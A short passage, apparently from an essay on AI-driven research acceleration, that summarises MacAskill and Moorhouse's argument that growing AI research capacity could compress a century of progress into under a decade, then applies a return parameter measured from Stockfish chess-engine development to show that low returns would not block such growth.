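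Some forecasts of rapid progress don't require the loop to sustain itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They attribute AI's growth to a roughly 4.5-fold annual increase in training computation, better algorithms that cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold, and improvements after the main training that add roughly another factor of three. Once AI does as much intellectual work as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

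The low return measured for Stockfish would not prevent this. With r at 0.825, research effort that grows by 5% a year supports efficiency growth of about 4%, but effort that grows tenfold a year eventually supports almost sevenfold growth. Chess programmers never had anything like that increase. Even on Fishtest, testing grew by only 23% a year.
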